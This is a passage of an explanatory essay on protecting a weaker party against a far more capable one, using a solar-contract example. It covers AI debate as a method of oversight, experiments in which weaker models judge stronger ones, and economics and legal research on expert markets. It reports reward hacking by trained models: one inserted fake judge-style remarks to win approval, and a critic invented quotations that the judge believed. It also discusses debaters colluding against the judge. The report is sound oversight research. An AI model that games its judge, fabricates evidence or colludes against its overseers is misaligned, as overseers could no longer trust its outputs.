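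A large quantum computer would break the first three, and AI research has raised a more immediate doubt. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the schemes. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, which suggests that the older schemes are the ones at risk. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

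LWE is in a better position. In November 2026 a group of cryptographers reviewed new results from Anthropic, including a quantum attack on some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that this attack needs vastly more computation against current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on versions without that structure, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind those versions. Ryan (2026) also says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography, which includes LWE.

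A weaker party should therefore prefer a proof based on unstructured LWE. Even then, a much better reasoner might have found an attack and kept it private, a risk that the interactive proof about overcharges avoids.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The homeowner could also bring in a second strong party, a critic, to argue against the contractor. Suppose the contractor says she will never pay more than $40,000, and the critic replies that selling the house after a late payment would cost her $55,000. The contractor points to a cap in clause 31, and the critic says the cap ends when the house is sold. The homeowner can then settle the dispute by reading one clause.

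In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too hard for her to answer alone if two debaters with unlimited computing power keep narrowing their disagreement.

Real debaters can't compute everything, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose he claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. His opponent can run a quick test and learn that the claim is false. But he splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false, and his opponent would have to factor the number to find it. If she has to challenge one assertion, she will almost always choose a true one and lose.

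In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. One remedy is to make the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. The person must then check all of it rather than only a small part.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent instead estimates the probability that each assertion is true. The prover must then choose one assertion and say whether her estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that assertion. In the example, she could give each assertion a probability of 99.9 per cent. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because he doesn't know where the factor is either. His argument needs all thousand assertions to be true, so a slight doubt about each is enough to undermine it.

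Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win if he has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The thousand-range argument is unstable, so the judge would reject it even if the number were prime, and an honest prover would need a different argument.

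Stability was hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

The result has two limitations for the homeowner. She needs an estimator with roughly the contractor's computing power, so she can't do the estimating herself. The theorem also concerns average performance on questions drawn from a fixed distribution, but a contractor can choose a contract on which the method does badly.

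### Experiments with weaker judges

In earlier experiments with language models, debate helped most when the debaters could quote evidence that the judge could not see. The homeowner has the whole contract, so tests in which the judge sees everything are closer to her case. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran such a test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

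A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic (the same model in a different role) agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the gain from adding the critic, measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
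|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by the gpt-oss judge and found that it had done its own check in 82 per cent of those reached without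 a critic and 31 per cent of those reached with one.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs, but it suggests that a homeowner who hires a critic should check each objection rather than take the critic's word for it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when the stronger model has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it only when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself.

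Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even as the judge approved more of its answers. The model had learned to insert remarks made to look like the judge's or the critic's, and partway through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up as training continued. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

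The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal from the first model helped in this case, but not in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, who did no training. In another test, the critic learned to recognise correct answers but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them. So the homeowner might have an honest ally who knows about the trap but can't persuade her it exists.

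These gaps in ability are also small compared with the ones that worry people about advanced AI. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four methods of supervision. In that study, debate worked best at a given gap, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Choosing the claim, and debaters who gain together

Each of these experiments used questions with known answers. There is no answer key for whether a contract is fair, so the homeowner must first turn that question into a precise claim, such as "I never pay more than $40,000". Canetti and colleagues accept that some requirements are hard to make precise, such as a regulator's requirement that a firm respect the spirit of a law. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one when the question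 is subjective.

A precise claim can still rest on a false input. The contractor could prove that his price splits the surplus equally given his stated cost. But if he has overstated the cost, he keeps more than half, like the television seller who exaggerated his minimum price. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the step from the stated cost to the price. The homeowner would need separate evidence of the cost, such as an audit of the contractor's accounts.

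Debate has a further weakness if both debaters can profit at the judge's expense. Suppose the critic earns $100 for winning, and a hidden clause is worth $6,000 to the contractor. The contractor can offer the critic $3,000 to argue about something else, which leaves both of them better off.

Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this when they told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. During training, the first debater soon went back to solving problems correctly despite the instruction, and it reached about its usual peak accuracy. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable. But whatever one debater won, the other still lost, so the test is weak evidence about debaters who can share a gain.

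The homeowner could make the contractor post a bond that goes to whoever finds a trap. If the bond is $7,000, a critic who finds the clause will want at least that much to keep quiet, which is more than the $6,000 the clause is worth to the contractor. So if he expects the critic to find the clause, he does better to leave it out. But the homeowner has to set the bond without knowing what a trap might be worth. Like a fine on banks that sell rigged portfolios, the bond could also punish an honest contractor for a trap he didn't know about.

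## Laboratory experiments with human clients and bidders

A safeguard that works in theory can fail if people do not behave as the theory assumes. Economists test this by paying volunteers, often students, to act out simplified deals, and changing one rule at a time. The volunteers who play experts are given more information than those who play clients, but are no cleverer. The results are therefore good evidence of how a rule works when one side knows more, but much weaker evidence of how it works when one side reasons far better.

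### Hiring an expert to diagnose and repair

Suppose the homeowner's solar panels stop working. The problem may be minor (a blown fuse) or major (a failed inverter), and only the electrician can tell which. He can cheat her in three ways:

- Undertreatment: he changes the fuse when the inverter has failed, so the panels still don't work.
- Overtreatment: he replaces the inverter when she only needed a fuse.
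- Overcharging: he changes the fuse and bills her for an inverter.

Liability requires the expert to solve the client's problem, which prevents undertreatment. Verifiability lets the client see which service he provided, so he cannot overcharge her, but she still doesn't know whether she needed that service.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested both rules on 936 students. In each round, an expert posts a price for a minor service and a price for a major one. The client sees the prices and decides whether to hire him, knowing only that her problem is equally likely to be minor or major. If she does, he learns which it is, provides a service and charges one of his prices. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to her. The minor service costs him 2 points and the major one 6. If she doesn't hire him, each of them gets 1.6 points.

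In theory, the market collapses if neither rule applies, because a selfish expert always provides the minor service and charges the major price. The minor service solves half of the problems, so it is worth 5 points to the client on average, and she will pay no more than 3 (prices are whole numbers). At that price the expert would earn 1 point, less than the 1.6 he gets without a deal.

Under liability, the expert solves every problem but always charges the major price. The client expects this and accepts a major price of up to 8. At a price of 8, she keeps 2 points and the expert earns 4 on average, because his costs average 4.

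Under verifiability, he can post prices of 6 and 10. He then earns 4 points from either service, so he has no reason to provide the wrong one. She pays 8 on average and again keeps 2. Either rule should therefore produce the largest possible surplus, and in this example both divide it the same way.

The students behaved differently:

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
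| Clients who hired the expert | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency (share of the possible surplus achieved) | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overtreatment of minor problems | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Client's average points | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |
| Expert's average points | 2.69 | 3.44 | 2.58 | 3.10 |

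Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability made almost no difference. Without liability, clients would have done better on average by never hiring anyone. With liability alone, clients gained 0.52 points over having no deal, while experts gained 1.84.

### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability works in theory because the expert sets prices that earn him the same from either service. The experts set such prices only about 4 per cent of the time. Their most common choice was to charge 6 for the minor service and 8 for the major one, which earns the expert 4 points from the minor service and only 2 from the major one. These prices look fair because each side would earn 3 points on average if the expert were always honest. If he always provides the minor service, however, the client pays 6 for something worth 5 to her on average.

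Even experts who set equal profits on both services provided the major service to 40 per cent of the clients who needed only the minor one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some experts dislike earning less than their clients. At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 points whichever service he provides. A client with a minor problem earns 6 points if he treats her correctly and 2 if he overtreats her, so he can reduce her earnings to match his own without earning less himself.

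Under verifiability, even a small motive can therefore lead an otherwise indifferent expert to act against the client's interests. Liability rules out the most harmful abuse whatever his motives. Under liability alone, he also has little reason to overtreat her, since he can charge for the major service without paying to provide it.

Some experts were kinder than the theory assumes. When neither rule was in force, 27 per cent of them provided the right service in every round, which helps explain why the market did not collapse.

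Liability in the laboratory was also free and perfectly enforced. A real court may be unable to tell whether a patient's pain has gone, and a repair can fail because of something the client did. Clients in the experiment still paid for the protection through higher prices, which averaged 7.77 under liability and 7.08 with neither rule.

### Competition, reputation and second opinions

The full experiment had sixteen versions. In some, clients could choose among four experts, and in some they could recognise experts they had dealt with before.

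Competition cut prices by about 2 points. With neither liability nor verifiability in force, it raised the share of clients who hired an expert from 45 to 73 per cent, but efficiency did not improve (18 per cent without competition, 13 per cent with it). Low prices attracted clients, and the experts undertreated 73 per cent of those with major problems. With verifiability alone, competition raised efficiency from 16 to 34 per cent, still far below the level under liability without competition.

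Under liability, competition shifted surplus from experts to clients. Clients' average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56 points, while experts' fell from 3.44 to 1.23, which was less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

Reputation did little to protect clients. When neither rule was in force, letting clients recognise experts raised hiring from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging, but undertreatment stayed at about the same level. Clients knew only how an expert had treated them, and a client with a minor problem learned nothing about how the expert would have treated a major one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have made clients too trusting.

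Later experiments give further reasons not to rely on market pressure. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed. Overtreatment was rare in the 2011 experiment, but it can be common when somebody else pays. Huck, Lünser and colleagues (2014) simulated a medical market in *Medical Insurance and Free Choice of Physician Shape Patient Overtreatment*. Doctors who could profit from overtreating patients with mild problems did so 26.3 per cent of the time, and 70.9 per cent of the time when the patients had insurance.

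A client can also ask another expert, as the homeowner might do by hiring a critic. *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, clients sought more of them, but overtreatment fell no further. Having the option of a second opinion may therefore matter more than how often clients use it.

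In a test with real computer repairs, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, found that telling the repairer another expert's opinion neither made repairs more successful nor lowered the average price. A client who shares a second opinion still relies on the repairer to do the work.

### Bidding honestly

Li tested whether people make fewer mistakes under obviously strategy-proof rules, which let them see without working through cases that honesty is best. He put 144 people into groups of four to bid for money prizes. Half the groups used sealed second-price auctions, and the others used ascending auctions, which are obviously strategy-proof.

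If everyone bids honestly, the price in both the sealed and ascending auctions should equal the second-highest bidder's value for the prize. In the first five rounds, prices differed from this value by an average of $8.04 in the sealed auctions and $3.19 in the ascending auctions. In the next five, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77. With honest bidding, the winner would gain only about $4 on average, which is less than the average error in the sealed auctions in both sets of rounds.

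People also made mistakes in a much simpler task. Four players received random priorities and then divided four prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. In one version, each player submitted a ranking, and a computer went through the players in order of priority, giving each the prize they had ranked highest among those left. Players could not gain by ranking a smaller prize above a larger one, yet 29 per cent of the rankings did so. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first, perhaps because players thought they had a better chance of getting it.

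In the other version, players took turns picking a prize. The outcome differed from that of perfect play in 7 per cent of these games, compared with 36 per cent of the games that used rankings. Li later ran a single round with 404 people and prizes twelve times as large, and the rates were 8 and 40 per cent, so higher stakes apparently did not make ranking easier.

An ascending auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, and only one of them makes honesty obvious. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch discuss this problem in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*. Their experiment reproduced Li's auction results and added intermediate formats, including one in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price clock work through them.

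After the first three rounds, showing the result on a clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed to ascending auctions, and seeing when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40 per cent. Letting people decide as the price rose, which is what makes honest bidding the obvious choice, accounted for only 12 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The first round is more relevant to a homeowner who signs one solar contract in her life, because she does not get three practice rounds. In that round, people did make significantly fewer mistakes in auctions where they decided as the price rose. This could be because ascending auctions are more familiar. In a less familiar variant, deciding as the price rose gave no advantage even in the first round, although the bidders had already played ten ordinary auctions by then.

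### Explaining why honesty is safe

Changing the explanation of a rule is easier than changing the rule. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 542 people each received one of five explanations of deferred acceptance, the procedure that matches doctors to hospitals. All participants used the same procedure to compete with three computerised players for four prizes over ten rounds. None of the explanations advised them how to rank the prizes. They then answered eighteen questions about whether a different ranking could have got them a better prize and how to earn the most.

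| What the explanation covered | Score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps of the procedure | 56% | 56% |
| The steps, arranged as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| A plain-language textbook definition of truthfulness | 62% | 53% |
| A menu, without the steps that produce it | 71% | 59% |

In the most successful explanation, participants were told only that they would get their highest-ranked prize from a menu set by the other players' rankings. Adding the steps that produce the menu made the explanation much less effective.

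Learning the steps did not help people see that honesty was safe. After training in the usual procedure, 76 per cent could work out a result without mistakes on their first attempt. In principle, they knew enough to prove that honesty was their best strategy. Yet they scored barely higher than people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure.

The people who understood the protection best had to take it on trust, because their explanation did not let them check it. A weaker party who distrusts the organiser might therefore do better with both explanations, using the short one to see what protects her and giving the full one to someone who can confirm that it is true.

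The explanations had only small effects on average behaviour. But participants who scored above roughly 75 to 80 per cent on the questions mostly ranked the prizes honestly in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds, compared with about half for everyone else. Partly understanding the rule seems to have had little effect on how often participants ranked honestly.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

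Suppose the homeowner hires an adviser who earns a commission from the contractor. The law might require him to tell her about the commission so that she can allow for his bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes two experiments by Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in which this kind of disclosure made the advice worse.

The first experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to clients, who saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, while others earned more when the client's estimate was too high.

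| | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4. Clients placed less weight on the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew. They also earned less per round when they knew about the conflict ($1.25 against $1.59), although the difference was only marginally significant.

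Cain gives two reasons why a warning might make advice worse. An adviser who expects his client to discount his advice can exaggerate more to compensate, and he may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Clients also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know it is unreliable.

People tended to underestimate the value of the coin jars, which made the jars an imperfect test. When the adviser disclosed a conflict, the clients' average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset this tendency. Individual estimates were nevertheless further from the truth.

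The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Clients had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to handwrite a disclosure suggested $255,000. Clients again discounted the advice too little.

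In 2019 Sunita Sah published a direct replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Like the original, it found little or no evidence that disclosure made clients' estimates higher or less accurate, or that it led them to discount the advice more. The case that disclosure harms clients is therefore weaker than the case that it encourages advisers to exaggerate, but disclosure also does little to protect clients if it doesn't change what they do.

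Disclosure may work better when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict of interest. The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not refuse the payments that biased them. Sah and Loewenstein report in *Nothing to Declare* that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead advisers to avoid conflicts. A disclosure rule could therefore help the homeowner even if she makes poor use of what she learns, because some advisers would turn down the commission.

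### Senders who choose needless complexity

The solar contractor can disclose every term and still make the contract hard to understand. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, studied this in a game that 294 people played for 30 rounds each. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10 and must report it truthfully, but can report it as a list of up to twenty numbers that add up to it. For example, the sender could report 3 as "3" or as "8, −6, 5, −4". The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the total and earns more for being accurate, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

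If receivers were suspicious enough, almost nobody would use a long report. A sender with a 10 would show it plainly, so receivers would take a long report to mean 9 or less. A sender with a 9 would then also want to show it plainly. The same reasoning would apply to each lower number until only senders with a 1 had nothing to gain from being clear.

More than 72 per cent of the time, senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 wrote reports containing at least fifteen numbers. Senders with middling secret numbers did so about a third of the time. Long reports benefited senders, since receivers guessed 4.2 on average when reports had sixteen to twenty numbers, while the secret number averaged 3.6. Senders kept using long reports throughout the game, even though everyone learned the secret number after each round.

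Most receivers knew that a long report was a bad sign. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the numbers behind the longest reports averaged 2.5, which was too low. Jin and colleagues think overconfidence partly explains why receivers guessed too high, since 34 per cent of participants overestimated their score on a test of similar sums. Another 13 per cent or so, some of whom may also have been overconfident, thought the numbers behind long reports were higher than they were. Both groups tended to guess too high by more than other participants did.

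An example with invented numbers shows how overconfidence can mislead someone who is already suspicious. Suppose that 5 in every 100 long reports hide a 7, and that a receiver adds up a quarter of all long reports wrongly, with her mistakes spread evenly over the other nine numbers. Out of 100 long reports, she will get 7 correctly just under four times and wrongly two to three times. When she gets 7, there is therefore about a 41 per cent chance that she is wrong, in which case the true number is probably lower. If she trusts her arithmetic completely, she will guess 7 whenever she gets 7.

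This experiment comes closer than the others to cognitive asymmetry, because the receiver has all the facts and struggles only to work out what they imply. But the gap is small enough that she could close it with a calculator and a few more minutes. A much more capable party could write terms whose implications she would never work out.

One remedy is to require simpler disclosure. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found, in a model and an experiment, that requiring senders to be precise conveyed more information and left naive receivers better off. The homeowner could similarly reject any offer that doesn't state her total cost as a single figure. This rule would never exclude an honest sender in the game of Jin and colleagues, because senders could always report a single number. But the cost of a solar contract may depend on future tariffs and repairs, so an honest contractor might be unable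 to give her one figure without charging extra to cover the risk.

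## Field studies of expert markets, and the legal rules for unequal parties

Researchers can find out how often experts cheat in their ordinary work by sending them test customers, who are assistants following a script. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, the taxi drivers, repairers and dentists don't know that someone is studying them. The method works only if the researchers know which service the customer needed.

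### Test customers in taxis, repair shops and dental practices

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and three colleagues arranged 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three passengers set out on the same route within minutes of one another, each carrying a GPS logger. A "local" gave the destination in Greek. A "visitor" did the same but added that he didn't know the city. A "foreigner" said the same as the visitor, but in English. Because one tariff applies throughout Greece, a driver could expect the visitor to know how fares work but not the best route, and the foreigner to know neither.

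Balafoutas (2013) reports in *Don't get taken for a ride* that taxi drivers took visitors and foreigners on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. The extra distance cost less than €1 on average. False bills cost passengers more. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* that drivers overcharged 23 per cent of foreigners and 6 per cent of Greek speakers, typically by about €3.

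The local and the visitor differed only in what they said about knowing the city, so that difference must have caused the longer detours. The cause of the overcharging is less certain. A passenger who speaks English probably doesn't know the tariff, but he is also an outsider, and Kerschbamer and Sutter accept that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

Every passenger had the same legal right to the correct fare, and the tariff was public. Drivers cheated far more often when the passenger seemed unable to check the fare. They still charged 77 per cent of foreigners correctly, although they were unlikely to see them again.

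An expert may also cheat more when the client has little reason to check. In 400 later rides, drivers were about 17 per cent more likely to overcharge passengers who said that their employer would reimburse the fare, though they did not take these passengers on longer detours.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter ran a similar test on 61 computer repair shops in Austria. They disabled a memory module in identical computers, which produced an error message that any competent repairer could interpret. Some customers asked for a bill, and others said they needed one for an insurance claim. The average price was €70 when customers didn't mention insurance and €129 when they did.

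About two thirds of the increase came from extra working time, roughly half an hour on the bill for a job that takes 10 to 15 minutes. The rest came from unnecessary repairs, which shops made only when the customer had mentioned insurance. The researchers learned this by having their university's IT department inspect the computers afterwards, which few real customers could do.

The researchers assigned shops to the two scripts at random, so they can attribute the higher price to the mention of insurance. They have less evidence about the repairers' motives. In a survey, repair shops mostly explained the difference by saying that insured customers care less about the cost, but repairers might also feel less guilty about overcharging an insurance company.

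For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth. According to the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers, such decay should not be filled. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28 per cent) recommended at least one filling. Each of the fifty proposed one to six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they picked at least thirteen different teeth.

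Half of the dentists heard that the patient had also sent his X-ray to an online service for a diagnosis. Of these, 27 per cent recommended a filling, compared with 29 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling dentists about a second check therefore had little effect. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may expect to be able to justify their advice whatever the online diagnosis is. A taxi driver would find it harder to justify a detour to a passenger who has a map.

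The man's appearance seemed to matter more. Among dentists who heard nothing about the online service, 38 per cent recommended fillings when he dressed modestly and 20 per cent when he dressed expensively. Gottschalk and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot choose between them.

Dentists who recommended fillings had shorter waits for an appointment, averaging about six working days compared with ten for the others. They may have been trying to fill empty hours, but the researchers could not assign waiting times at random, and some waits may have been short because patients avoid dentists they think are bad. Some of the 50 dentists may also have misread the X-ray. Because all of them assessed the same man, the study cannot show how often dentists overtreat patients in general.

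The study does help to estimate the value of a second opinion. Suppose a patient thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of needing a filling. If dentists recommend one to everyone who needs it and to 28 per cent of those who don't, a filling recommended to her has a 53 per cent chance of being unnecessary. If it is unnecessary, a second dentist has a 72 per cent chance of catching the mistake, which would save her 535 francs. The second opinion is therefore worth about 200 francs to her on average, and the consultation costs about 93. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second opinion is worth more than it costs whenever the patient's initial chance of needing a filling is below 47 per cent. This assumes that the two dentists make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they had the same training or have the same reason to sell fillings.

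Incompetence is a larger problem in the evidence on car repairs. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a study in which Henry Schneider took a car with planted faults to garages 91 times. Mechanics proposed completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 per cent of visits and missed at least one real fault in about 80 per cent. A garage that misses a fault loses a paid repair, so dishonesty is unlikely to be the only cause. The result is similar for the customer, who cannot tell a mistaken diagnosis from a dishonest one.

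### Complicated products and unread terms

Some financial products are as hard to value as the homeowner's solar contract. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) examined 53,541 "structured products" that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. These investments pay according to a formula, usually one tied to share prices.

The payout of a French product called Fixeo, for example, depended on an index of large eurozone companies. If the index was at or above its starting level after eighteen months, the product ended and paid back 112 per cent of the buyer's money. Otherwise it ran for three years, then paid 124 per cent if the index was at or above its starting level and 100 per cent if the index had fallen by no more than 40 per cent. If the index had fallen further, the buyer bore the whole fall, so she lost nothing after a 40 per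 cent fall but 41 per cent of her money after a 41 per cent fall.

Célérier and Vallée count three features in this formula: the early ending, the fixed bonus and the exposure to large losses. For 141 products tied to the same index, they estimated the bank's hidden markup by comparing the price with the bank's cost of covering its promises. Each additional feature was associated with a yearly markup 0.34 percentage points higher, or about 1.7 points over five years. Among products that had matured, each additional feature was associated with a yearly return about 0.4 points lower.

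These are correlations, because the banks chose which products to complicate. The markup sample is also small and covers only two months. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan et al., 2023) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, designers make products more complex but better when their interests are closer to the buyer's, and more complex and worse when they face strong demand or weak competition. A buyer who rejected every complex product would therefore lose some good deals.

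*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) provides more direct evidence that some conditions exist mainly to make a product look attractive. Banks added fine-print conditions that raised the advertised return by 11 percentage points on average, but not the return investors received.

Most software buyers don't read the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

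This is a problem for the popular argument that standard contracts should not be regulated because a few careful buyers protect everyone else. Suppose a seller earns $50 from each of 1,000 buyers, and a fairer refund clause would cost it $2,000. If 100 buyers read the terms and leave when the clause is missing, the seller loses $5,000 by omitting it. If only two do, the seller loses $100, so it has no reason to spend $2,000 on the clause. In an earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) estimated that software sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to promise maintenance and support.

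The study does not show that the licences were unfair, because a seller might offer decent terms to protect its reputation even if nobody reads them. The argument about careful buyers also assumes that sellers cannot tell who is careful. In Athens the drivers could tell who knew the city, or thought they could, so the locals' knowledge did little to protect the foreigners.

### Disclosure rules

Governments often respond by requiring the stronger side to disclose more. The weaker side still has to do the checking, and the measured effects are small. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of the US Truth in Lending Act, which required lenders to state their interest rates in a standard way. The share of families who could accurately estimate the rate on their own loans rose from 14 to 21 per cent.

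Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying software licences more prominently attracted few extra readers. Those who did read a licence were just as likely to buy when it was one-sided. Disclosure rules may even encourage sellers to move charges to places the rules don't cover. Célérier and Vallée suggest that a 2007 European directive requiring banks to disclose fees gave them more reason to hide their profit inside a product's formula.

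Some regulators have limited the complexity itself. In 2010 the French market authority allowed at most three features in the formula of a structured product that put the buyer's capital at risk. By Célérier and Vallée's count, Fixeo would just have met this limit. Norway had banned sales of structured products to ordinary investors in 2008.

### How other legal rules would treat one clause

Under several older rules, a court or an adviser checks the agreement, or the stronger side bears the loss from unclear or unfair terms. The details differ between countries. Suppose, for example, that the homeowner's solar contract does mention the roof, in clause 27: "If the roof needs work, the customer shall pay the costs of removing the panels, at the contractor's rates at that time." In year twelve she needs a new roof. The contractor bills her $6,000 to remove the panels and $6,000 to put them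 back. Any other firm would do both jobs for a total of $4,000.

**Ambiguity.** Courts in many countries interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. "Removing" could mean only taking the panels down, or it could include putting them back. The first reading favours the homeowner, so she owes $6,000. The rule protects her even if she didn't notice the ambiguity when she signed, and it gives the contractor a reason to write clearly. But it doesn't protect her from a harsh term that is clear. The contractor could write "removing and refitting" in the next contract and collect the full $12,000.

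Under the doctrine of unconscionability, an American court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. It usually looks for both an unfair process, such as a hidden clause that the customer had no real chance to refuse, and an unreasonably one-sided result. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court refused to make a couple on welfare pay the rest of a $900 price for a freezer worth at most $300. The homeowner's bill is also three times the normal price, so a court might reduce it. She can't count on this, because judges apply the doctrine sparingly and assess a term by the circumstances at signing. She also has to show what the work normally costs, which is easy for solar panels but might be impossible for a service that only the stronger side understands.

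**Fiduciary duty.** A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in the client's interest. The contractor is not a fiduciary, so he may bargain in his own interest. If the homeowner's lawyer had recommended the contract in return for a secret commission, the homeowner could claim that commission from the lawyer. When a fiduciary makes a deal with a client, courts often require the fiduciary to prove that it was fair. This rule shifts more of the burden of checking to the stronger party than the rule on ambiguity does, because a deal that nobody can explain counts against that party.

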